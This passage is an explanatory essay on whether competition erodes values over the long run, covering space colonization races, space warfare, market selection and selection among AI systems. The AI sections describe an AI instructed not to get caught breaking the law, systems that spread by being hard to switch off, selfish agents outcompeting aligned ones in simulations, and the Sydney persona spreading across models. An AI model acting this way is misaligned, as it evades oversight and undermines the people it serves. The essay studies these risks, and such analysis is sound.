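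Hanson assumes that an empty oasis goes to whoever lands first, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. A colony that already owned the next star could send one slow, sturdy seed whenever it liked, but without property rights it has to get there before its neighbours. In an exchange on his blog, Hanson compared this with the Homestead Act, the American law that gave public land to settlers. He thought the case that a race makes people settle too fast was clearer for space, because his model contains little innovation or infrastructure, whereas early settlers on the American frontier left roads and towns for those who followed.

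### How selection works at the frontier

Hanson also assumes that colonists' values vary and that colonies can act on them. Selection at the frontier then favours the highest average speed, which counts stops as well as flight:

average speed = distance flown / (time at the oasis + time in flight)

A colony could raise this by leaving sooner, flying faster or flying further between stops. But a colony that leaves sooner has built less, faster seeds take more resources to launch, and fewer seeds survive a longer flight.

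At the leading edge, on average, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found a new colony. If two survived, the colony could have launched fewer seeds slightly earlier, still replaced itself, and pulled ahead. Its descendants would form the new leading edge.

Suppose, for illustration, that a colony starts with enough material for one seed and doubles it every 10 years. After 200 years it has used up the best material, and each doubling then takes 40 years. Its seeds fly at half the speed of light, half of those still flying fail every 20 light-years, and setting up at a new oasis takes 50 years.

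| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Average speed (% of light speed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | About 1,000 | 200 light-years | 36% |
| 200 | About 1 million | 400 light-years | 38% |
| 600 | About 1 billion | 600 light-years | 32% |

The fastest colonists leave after 200 years, just as their growth slows. Hanson derives this result more generally, since while growth is rapid, each extra year at the oasis adds enough seeds to make up for the delay. He suggests that colonists who wanted their descendants to stay at the frontier would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here had started to slow.

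In this model, making seeds tough enough to halve their death rate per light-year would cut the number needed for a 400-light-year flight from a million to a thousand, so a colony could put up to a thousand times as many resources into each one. Hanson also finds that nearly all the seeds leave at about the same time, which means a single burst uses up almost everything a colony has built.

Most colonists fall behind through bad luck and arrive after others have taken the best oases. These latecomers stay longer at each stop and settle for poorer sites.

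### What the fire would leave behind

Hanson never estimates what fraction of the resources the race would consume, though his paper's title suggests that little would survive. He compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Similarly, a region that colonists had passed through could still be full of unused resources. Colonists in a hurry want material that supports fast growth, and projects such as capturing most of a star's light may take too long to be worthwhile.

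The fraction burned could therefore be tiny. If colonists used all of the Sun's light for a million years to launch seeds, they would use about 0.02% of the light it has yet to emit, and less than a ten-millionth of the energy contained in its mass. The fraction would be much larger if they could turn matter into energy quickly, perhaps by feeding it to small black holes, because they could then burn the mass itself as well as the light.

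Hanson returned to the model ten years later in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* and made the waste explicit by assuming that colonists can't quickly reuse the resources they spend on settlement. He added that if every colony launched everything it had, only wreckage and abandoned colonies would remain behind the frontier. But a colony could leave a few people behind with almost no loss of speed, and their descendants could rebuild it and resettle the oases nearby.

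That matters because most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier. Hanson thinks these regions' character would depend on which colonists the racers left behind. Selection at the frontier works only weakly against leaving people behind, so these colonists' values could be somewhat arbitrary. They might build concert halls, or nothing anyone would want. Settlers who followed the expand-first strategy that the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) describes could leave behind people who wanted to live well.

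The frontier therefore threatens good values less than the wildfire image suggests, provided that those values survive the race in some form. Hanson warns that local selection would eventually favour some stayers over others, though he doesn't work out which. He gives his assumptions, taken together, at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

### If settlers can get there in one or two jumps

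Selection needs many generations to work. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in hops of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations. If one kind of colonist leaves 0.1% more descendants than another at each hop, the ratio of the first kind to the second will grow about 22,000-fold by the far side. If the crossing takes two hops, the ratio will grow by only 0.2%.

In *Space races* (2018), Sandberg starts from the second possibility. His probes fly directly to other galaxies, build copies of themselves there, and send the copies to that galaxy's stars. With so few generations, selection has little opportunity to turn settlers into power maximisers. Hanson's 2008 chapter excludes this case by assuming that no seed can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably in a single voyage.

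Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how far a probe can safely fly. The number of probes needed for one to survive grows exponentially with distance. Sandberg concludes that a few probes are enough for shorter trips, but that beyond a nearly sharp cutoff the number becomes enormous. He doesn't know where that cutoff lies, because it depends on how the probes are built and how much dust is in the way.

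He also calculates how much speed a group can get from a given stock of matter. Suppose it turns a fraction f of the matter into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. Their speed is then

v = c × √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. The formula leaves out the cost of stopping. The table applies it to a journey of a million light-years.

| Share of matter made into probes | Speed (% of light speed) | Years behind a light beam on arrival |
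| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 86.6% | 155,000 |
| 25% | 96.8% | 33,000 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 99.995% | 50 |

The gains in speed soon become tiny, but they could still determine who arrives first. A group that cut its fleet from 10% to 1% of its matter would arrive almost 5,000 years earlier.

Dust and heat limit how fast a probe can go. Near the speed of light, the thin gas between the stars hits a probe like a beam of radiation. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube would heat to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, while a long thin probe could travel at up to about 99.995%.

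Even very fast settlement needs little material compared with the amount it could reach. Sandberg calculates that the matter in one solar system could launch more than 5,000 tonnes of probes at about 96% of light speed towards each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe. He concludes that his analysis doesn't support the view that large-scale settlement would waste significant resources.

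Some groups might still get no share. If two groups start together and can observe each other, Sandberg finds that the richer one wins completely. It sends the same probes to the same places and uses its extra resources to make them faster. If the poorer group concentrated on a few targets, the richer group could do the same. A good civilisation might therefore get nearly everything with 51% of the resources and almost nothing with 49%. Christiano's hope that groups would keep influence in proportion to their starting resources would fail in both cases.

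The richer group can still lose through bad planning. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years to make the same trip. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their material to launch faster probes, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it must spend between 7 and 40 years gathering resources. The leader could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars first.

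So in Sandberg's model, starting wealth and good planning matter more than any long process of selection. That weakens the argument that selection at the frontier would erode good values, but it makes the values of whoever is richest at the start matter far more.

### What a race costs the racers

Even if selection has no time to work, competitors might waste resources just trying to beat each other. A commenter in an online discussion of strategy-stealing proposed a simple contest to show how. Two players each own half of galaxy 1. Each burns some of it, and they divide galaxy 2 in proportion to what they burned. If one player burns a and the other burns b, the first ends up with

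0.5 − a + a / (a + b)

Each player should keep burning resources until the next unit wins only as much as it uses up, which happens when b / (a + b)² = 1. For two identical players, this gives a = b = 0.25. They split galaxy 2 evenly and end up with 0.75 of a galaxy each, compared with 1 each if they had agreed not to race. The race burns a quarter of everything without giving either player a larger share of galaxy 2.

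A power maximiser is a worse opponent because it burns its whole 0.5. The best reply is to burn about 0.207, which wins 29% of galaxy 2 and leaves the player with 0.59 of a galaxy in total. More competitors also mean more waste. Together, n equal players burn (n − 1) / n of galaxy 1, so ten players burn 90% of it and a hundred burn 99%. Galaxy 2 survives intact however many players there are.

The size of the prize matters too. Suppose two identical players, who again own half a galaxy each, compete for several new galaxies at once.

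| Galaxies to be won | Amount each player burns | Share of all the galaxies burned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1% |

Once there are two or more galaxies to win, both players burn everything they have. The overall share burned falls as the number of galaxies grows, because the players' home galaxy becomes a smaller part of the total. The power maximiser also loses its advantage, because a player with good values now has just as much reason to burn everything.

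This helps explain why Hanson and Sandberg reach such different conclusions. At Hanson's frontier, a colony uses up nearly everything it has built to win about one new oasis, and its descendants do the same thousands of times. Sandberg's settlers stake perhaps one solar system, once or twice, on a prize that could include most of the reachable universe. Waste is greatest when settlers must repeatedly stake what they hold on a prize about as large.

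### Do extra resources keep winning territory?

In the contest, burning more than a rival always wins a larger share, however much both have already burned. People who expect little waste reject this assumption. They think a civilisation could use a tiny fraction of its resources to send huge numbers of probes at close to the maximum speed, and that burning more would then achieve almost nothing. If so, both players would stop early.

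A competitor that had reached the speed limit could still use more resources to send extra colony ships, or armed escorts to fight over each new system. Sandberg similarly thinks that competitors at the limit might launch large numbers of unreliable probes as "lottery tickets", and that this could in principle use up any amount of resources.

A probe's range also matters. If no probe can usefully fly more than, say, ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, settlers who have just taken one galaxy will always find unclaimed ones within reach. If they can also turn stars into energy quickly, they will have the means and the motive to burn that galaxy's resources. One commenter who had looked into the question at first thought uncoordinated settlement would probably squander most of a galaxy's resources, but later lowered his credence to about 30%. His reasons were the diminishing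 returns to speed, the difficulty of using up a star's energy quickly, and the likelihood that one or two hops would be enough to settle a galaxy. He thought the last reason was weaker for settlement between galaxies, and that nobody yet had a strong argument either way.

Besides burning fuel, a race could waste resources by pushing settlers to use them too early. Sandberg cites an argument that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the very distant future, when lower temperatures would let a computer do far more with each unit of energy. On this argument, early use could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. Settlers who feared losing their stars to a rival might use them immediately anyway. Sandberg therefore warns that settlement could do harm even though launching the probes takes few resources, because groups that have flown far apart can no longer enforce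 an agreement.

The possibility of war creates a further problem. Suppose two powers want the same galaxy, and either can launch an attack that has a 60% chance of winning it and a 40% chance of wrecking it. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of getting it. The kinder power rates its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and a wrecked galaxy at 0. The rival rates its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0.

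The kinder power has to decide first. Attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it. If it waits, the rival will attack, because the rival expects 1.8 from attacking and only 1.5 from even odds. The kinder power would then expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Withdrawing is worth 2, so it withdraws. Neither side burns anything, but the galaxy goes to the side that minded destroying it less. The theorem about copying an opponent's strategy doesn't help, because it assumes a fixed prize that no player can destroy.

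### Whether settlers could keep what they took

If defenders have the advantage in space, most wars there would not be worth starting. Millidge's 2025 essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* considers a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy, with the galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. He concludes that an attacker would have to use far more resources than a prepared defender, and probably more than it could gain by winning. He notes that he isn't a physicist and could be wrong about details.

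Rob Wiblin, who presented this analysis in a 2026 video for the organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the three weapons that seem feasible under known physics. The most alarming is a laser powered by all the stars in a galaxy. It would give no warning, and by his figures it could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker would see the target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a planet on a predictable orbit but would almost certainly miss a habitat that kept changing course.

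An attacker could instead launch projectiles that travel at close to the speed of light and can steer towards a moving target. At 90% of light speed, they would arrive about a quarter of a million years after the light from their launch, so a watchful defender would have plenty of time to respond. The defender could make them miss with a small push from a laser, which would take far less energy than launching them did.

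Invasion fleets also have to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge explaining that ships must carry their braking fuel with them, and that their exhaust would point at the defenders like a beacon, probably for thousands of years. By Sandberg's formula, the fuel needed to stop from 87% of light speed would make a ship with a perfect rocket weigh 3.7 times as much as its cargo, and one with a fusion rocket about 64,000 times as much. Magnetic sails could slow a ship without fuel, but they would also give off radiation that the defenders could see.

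Defence still takes resources. Wiblin describes a cautious civilisation that pulls the hydrogen out of its stars and scatters it among billions of moving habitats, which is somewhat less efficient than collecting starlight around a fixed star. If the most productive structures are too large to dodge attacks, staying safe could mean giving up much of what a galaxy can produce.

The essay *Colder Wars* is more pessimistic, arguing that mutual deterrence would not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. Millidge partly allows for this, accepting that a young civilisation that hasn't yet spread out could be highly vulnerable to a first strike. Every civilisation would be young when the race began, so defence might be weakest when rivals had most to gain from attacking.

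Wiblin expects few of the universe's resources to be wasted, because first settlers would be hard to dislodge. That is a good reason to expect few wars between mature civilisations, but it doesn't rule out a wasteful race to arrive first. Strong defence could even make the race more intense, because arriving first is worth much more if the first settlers keep a galaxy for billions of years than if someone else could take it later.

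The same problem affects the most specific estimate of the danger. As a rough personal judgement, one commenter put the chance of defence dominance in space at about 80%, and inferred that leaving power maximisers entirely unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The estimate also leaves out weapons that only destroy, such as a way to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread at close to the speed of light.

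An 80% chance that defence is easier implies a 20% expected loss only if power maximisers take everything when attack is easier and nothing when defence is easier. But defence doesn't protect unclaimed galaxies. If power maximisers got half of the unclaimed resources when defence is easier, the expected loss would be 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 60%. If they got 5%, it would be 24%. The loss therefore depends heavily on how much power maximisers control when the race begins, which in turn depends on how strongly competition has already favoured them.

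## What history, markets and AI show about selection on values

Nobody has observed selection acting on values over a million years, so any estimate of its strength has to come from shorter cases, the longest of which is the spread of farming.

### How farming won

Assadi argues that farmers won through numbers, and that the foragers they defeated had to move away, die or take up farming. If a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the farmers can be hungrier and sicker and still outnumber the foragers ten to one. After thousands of years of this competition, nearly everyone in the world was a farmer.

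The writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it. One band could have refused to farm, but only worldwide coordination could have stopped its neighbours, and Stone Age technology made such coordination impossible.

Assadi treats the poor health of early farmers as established, but conflict over land as only a plausible interpretation of the research on how farming spread. Farming could also spread without any group dying out where foragers copied their farming neighbours.

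Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, summarises a talk that generalised from such cases. The talk argued that the way a society is organised affects both how well its members live and how well it competes, so a technology that looks harmless can lower welfare if it gives an advantage to institutions that are bad for the people in them. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The mechanism is hard to dispute, but one well-known case doesn't show how often it operates. Millidge's example of liberal societies outcompeting others suggests that competition can also favour institutions that are good for their members.

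As far as anyone can tell, farming also changed how people lived more than what they cared about. Early farmers presumably loved their children and enjoyed music, as foragers did. Farming is therefore good evidence that competition can make people worse off for a very long time, but much weaker evidence that it can remove their values. The result was not permanent either, because industry later transformed the farming world. Assadi warns that people may not be rescued this way again. If technology eventually stops changing, the practices that are advantageous at that point could stay dominant indefinitely.

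### Two centuries of apparent freedom

Average income worldwide is more than ten times what it was in 1820, yet the average woman has fewer than half as many children as in the 1960s. If selection had been the main influence on behaviour, people would have used their new wealth to have more children.

Practices that seem to put a society at a competitive disadvantage also persist. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. A country that relaxed its rules could use more energy and lose fewer working days to illness from pollution. Some political constitutions and many features of world religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

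Assadi gives two reasons why this may mislead us about the long run. One is that growth must end if there is a limit to the wealth people can get from a fixed stock of resources. Population growth might then push incomes back down to subsistence, leaving people little to spare for anything beyond survival. The modern era would be a short break between two Malthusian periods. This scenario depends on population growing again, which groups such as the Amish could bring about despite falling birth rates elsewhere.

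The other reason is that technology has changed too fast for selection to keep up. Assadi points out that generals who prepare for the last war are making a mistake only if the next war will be different. Similarly, an institution that suits the age of steam has little time to spread before the age of electricity begins. If technology changes more slowly, the institutions that compete best will have time to spread.

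Two centuries is about eight generations. Suppose a custom gives families 1% more surviving children per generation than everyone else, and the children all keep the custom. In 200 years these families would grow by about 8% relative to the rest of the population, which historians could easily miss. In 10,000 years they would grow more than fiftyfold. Modern history therefore shows that a rich society can ignore weak selection for eight generations, not that it can do so for the roughly 40,000 generations in a million years.

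For selection on software, the number of generations matters more than the number of years. If AI speeds up invention and copying equally, each new technology might last for as many generations as before, and selection would have just as much opportunity to act on it.

### Which traders keep their wealth

Markets allow a more exact test, because economists can calculate who ends up with the money. In the mid-twentieth century, Milton Friedman and others argued that firms that happened to maximise profits would grow and the rest would fail, even if no manager understood why. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys what economists found when they worked out the equivalent argument for investors.

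The clearest results are for complete markets, in which people can buy a claim that pays out in any possible event. Suppose the total amount to consume stays within fixed limits. A trader's long-run fate then depends on a survival index:

survival index = log β − Σ pₛ × log(pₛ / qₛ)

Here β is the trader's discount factor. A value of 0.96 means the trader values satisfaction next year at 96% of the same satisfaction now. The sum measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are, where pₛ is the true probability of event s and qₛ is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are exactly right. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

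The table applies this to four imaginary traders who bet once a year on a fair coin and whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption.

| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index | Years for wealth to halve relative to the first trader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient and accurate | 0.99 | 50% | −0.0101 | – |
| Patient and nearly accurate | 0.99 | 51% | −0.0103 | 3,500 |
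| Patient and mistaken | 0.99 | 60% | −0.0305 | 34 |
| Impatient and accurate | 0.96 | 50% | −0.0408 | 23 |

The mistaken trader loses by paying too much for claims on heads, and the accurate traders profit by taking the other side. The impatient trader bets well but spends too much. Small errors take a long time to matter. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) likewise notes that traders who start with beliefs close to the truth may keep a large share of the market for some time before their share vanishes.

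Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) showed that among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out the rest. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) extended this to complete markets more generally and found that only patience and beliefs determine who survives.

The index doesn't depend on what a trader wants the money for, which supports Christiano's claim that selection favours patience rather than any particular goal. But a person who wants to relieve poverty today has to spend today, and so counts as impatient in this model, however admirable the cause. Selection also keeps favouring more patient traders. The traders in the table spend a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each year, so the impatient one spends 4% and the patient ones 1%. An equally accurate newcomer who spent 0.1% would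 displace them all. This process could continue until the survivors spend almost nothing on what they value.

### What changes with growth and missing markets

In a growing economy, values affect survival directly. If total consumption grows at a rate g, Blume and Easley's calculation adds δ × g to a trader's index, where δ is higher the more slowly extra consumption loses its appeal. δ is close to 1 for traders with nearly linear values, 0 for the logarithmic traders in the table, and negative for traders with more concave values.

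Suppose growth is 3% a year, and one trader has a δ of 0.5 and another a δ of −1. The difference in δ adds 0.045 a year to the first trader's advantage, more than the gap between the most and least patient traders in the table. The second trader, whose values are more concave, expects to be rich later and so sees little point in saving to be richer still. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) similarly finds that the less risk-averse trader survives when the economy grows. Growth therefore favours people who always want more, whether for happy lives or for power.

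When some markets are missing, traders with accurate beliefs can lose out to traders with mistaken ones. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two equally patient traders hold an asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, while the other believes it triples. The optimist saves more, and no contract lets the accurate trader bet against the mistake. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 16% after four periods and 2.5% after nine. If such a contract existed, the optimist's share would fall to zero instead.

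Markets for the far future are incomplete in this way because nobody can bet today with someone who will be born in 10,000 years. A group that wrongly expected paradise at the edge of the galaxy might save and expand more than its better-informed neighbours and end up with more of the galaxy.

Firms can also survive by serving their owners poorly. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result about firms whose profits vary at random. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out any earnings above a certain level, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that pay out less have a chance of lasting forever. After long enough, nearly all the surviving firms might be ones that accumulate more money than their owners would want.

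These models leave out most of what people dispute about the long run. They assume that traders live forever, never change their values and never lose their property to theft or war. They show which savers would win if property rights were secure, but not whether those rights would stay secure for a million years.

### Would selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will evolve much faster than people or firms, and that millions or billions of AI generations might pass within one human lifetime. The argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three because companies will adapt systems to different jobs, developers will build new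 systems out of old ones, and customers will copy whatever works best.

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it.

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, though. Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology is web browsers, which improved as people abandoned slow and insecure ones. When the conditions are met, some traits will spread, but which ones depends on who chooses.

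*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses this point against Hendrycks's conclusion. It argues that animals evolved a drive for dominance because they had to compete for food and other resources, whereas people keep the AI systems that are useful to them, which should make those systems submissive, even sycophantic, rather than domineering. Hendrycks agrees that usefulness helps a system spread, but adds that appearing useful and being hard to switch off help too. For example, if an office can remove one system in a minute but would need a year to replace another, the second is more likely to still be in use in ten years.

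The outcome may therefore depend on whether people can tell real help from the appearance of it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which aligned systems spend some of their resources on serving people, self-directed systems spend everything on copying themselves, and people can reward systems. In the model, selection favours zero alignment if people's rewards too rarely go to the aligned systems.

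A simpler calculation shows why there is a threshold. Suppose a system gives up 10 units of growth to serve people, and people give 15 units to any system they believe has served them. If they judge correctly with probability q, a helpful system gains 15q − 10 on average and a self-directed one gains 15(1 − q). Helpful systems spread faster only if q is above about 83%. People may judge that accurately when buying a translation, but not when buying advice they can't check.

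Hendrycks also notes that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, whereas later systems taught themselves and became harder to understand. This is evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence about selection on AI systems' own values. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even when nothing adapts. A developer who skips a safety test because a rival is about to launch is under competitive pressure, even if every AI system involved keeps the same goals.

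### Institutions that stop needing people

Human values could lose influence even if no AI system became selfish. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did the work, most of that money would go elsewhere, and so would the power to decide what the economy produces.

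Each step could be a sensible response to competition. A firm that insists on human managers falls behind a competitor whose AI makes decisions faster. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying against laws that would slow them down. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people who resist these pressures will eventually lose out to people who don't.

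Their argument about culture bears most directly on value erosion. Harmful ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could remove that limit by creating ideas and passing them to each other. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character had spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

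People might stay comfortable while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues compare this milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences but who have little cultural influence over the states they live in. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

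Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario is too simple because it includes only feedback that makes things worse and has society slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In past technological change, people have organised, fought and changed course, and Jedlička expects them to do so again. The mere expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

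That is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly. But past resistance took place in societies that depended on human labour, and strikers have less leverage when machines can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues have no direct evidence either, since, as they acknowledge, nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people. History doesn't show whether opposition would work under those conditions, or how long a successful movement could hold out against rivals that automated everything.

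### Selecting populations of AI agents

Researchers have recently begun to run selection on AI agents directly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same multiplication and subtraction problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions.

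Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. In one market, agents lost 500 for a wrong answer. In another, mistakes carried no penalty, but each token, the small piece of text that a language model produces at each step, cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that received a reworded copy of the instructions given to one of the five most profitable survivors. In a control version without money, they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. They ran each version ten times.

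| What the market penalised | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Nothing (control) | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The market that charged for tokens nearly eliminated correct answers, although it never penalised them. Working through a problem takes tokens, so agents that did the work went bankrupt. Nobody told the agents about the payment rules or gave them any feedback, so they couldn't have planned this. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from the same original agent.

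The experiment is a small working model of value erosion, in which accuracy stands in for art or leisure. It also supports Bostrom's proposal to change what competition rewards, since accuracy rose as soon as the market penalised inaccuracy. But the researchers chose a task in which they already knew that accuracy takes extra tokens, and accuracy isn't an ultimate value. Selection acted on written instructions and left the model itself unchanged, so the experiment can't show how well values learned in training would survive thousands of generations.

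*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation among 512 simulated users. Each user had one of three language models write a strategy, with either a selfish or a collective attitude. The strategies then played games in groups of 4 or 64. Between generations, users compared results with a random peer and tended to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. In the larger groups, the population settled on mostly selfish strategies that left everyone badly off.

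One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player keeps one unit or contributes it to a fund, which doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the group. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. A contributor gets back half of their own unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64, where they lose almost the whole unit by contributing. Players see only how many others contributed, so they can't single out someone who kept their unit.

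*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that a bias towards cooperation survived selection among 12 agents playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat. The paper notes that this appears to conflict with results from hundreds of agents. Both findings may hold, because a player with one partner can punish cheating, and memory of past cheating is among Millidge's conditions for cooperation. Neither experiment tested whether agents would keep caring about anyone who had nothing to offer them.

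*Interactive Alignment* (2026) comes closer to that question by simulating agents that divide resources between humans and themselves. When every agent began as a simple altruist, selfish mutants, which gave humans less, soon took over. Agents that restricted trade with selfish partners could counteract this. The most elaborate version of this strategy, which the paper calls recursive enforcement, kept resources flowing to humans for longer, but collapsed more steeply once selfish agents became common enough. The timing of the collapse depends on how often the simulation produces mutants, so it can't be converted into years. The result suggests that a society relying on this kind of enforcement would have to catch selfish agents while they were still rare, because a long period of stability wouldn't guarantee that the system was safe.

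## What lock-in could achieve, and how little control might be enough

Even if competition erodes values, locking in good values now makes sense only if people can make values last, and only if doing so is better than milder ways of restraining competition.

### How values could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution run by human-level AI could store its founders' values, act on them and defend them for millions of years.

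Writing preserves values badly because nobody can question a dead author. Readers of the Bible can't find out what its writers would have thought of genetic engineering. An emulation of a founder could answer such questions, and so could an AI that had discussed thousands of hard cases with the founders. Digital storage also makes damage easy to repair. Suppose each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular bit wrong. A majority vote among three copies gets that bit wrong about three times in 10,000, and a vote among nine copies about once in 80 million. Keeping copies on different continents would protect against earthquakes and fires that could destroy every copy in one place.

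Carrying out values is harder, because an AI has to keep learning and what it learns might change its values. Suppose the founders wanted to preserve democracy and, 50,000 years later, a million citizens merge into one mind. The institution could decide how many votes that mind should have by starting several fresh copies of the original AI judge, describing the case differently to each and comparing their verdicts. If the judges disagreed, a cautious institution might ban merging. It could even stop any philosophical inquiry that might unsettle its values, which would let incoherent or cruel values persist unexamined.

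The argument about defence assumes that the institution already dominates the world's armies and economy. AI systems would do all its essential work, so it would have no human soldiers who could mutiny. It could also afford to watch everyone if computing became cheaper. In 2022, renting chips with about the computing power of a human brain cost around $10 an hour. At that price, a full-time AI observer for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world produces. If chips became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 6% of today's output. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

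They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less certain that anyone could align the AI systems and rule out every kind of drift. A dominant institution would have an easier task than one facing competition, since it could ban more capable rival systems and take its time checking its own. They are most confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation willing to give up growth and new technology would have few sources of change left. They think stability for trillions of years, which would require leaving Earth, is more likely than not to be possible if no aliens interfere.

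In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill describes further mechanisms. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime could also design its citizens to approve of it, so it would not need secret police. A believer might remove his own capacity to doubt.

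A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves with each later period, its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81%. If the risk instead stayed at 10% a decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about one in 38,000. MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

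Hanson doubts that immortality would bring stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their aims often change a lot. Software can also last indefinitely, but it changes and tends to rot. He also sees good reason to doubt that future AI will keep its values in a separate module that learning can't affect.

These examples count against relying on immortality alone. They count less against a scheme of resets and supervision, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose because values might not be stored in a separate module, since no firm can regularly bring back its founder to check on the current managers. Rot is a harder problem: a perfect copy of a 1995 program may be useless on a modern computer because the hardware and software around it have changed. An institution could likewise preserve its original judge exactly and find that the judge's verdicts no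 longer made sense. Stopping the world from changing would prevent this, but it would also mean stagnation.

Hanson also doubts that any one power will take over the world, since he thinks this would require an AI that improved itself so suddenly that it left every rival behind. But this objection is about whether anyone will get the chance to lock in values, while *AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be possible if most of the world's powers agreed to lock them in.

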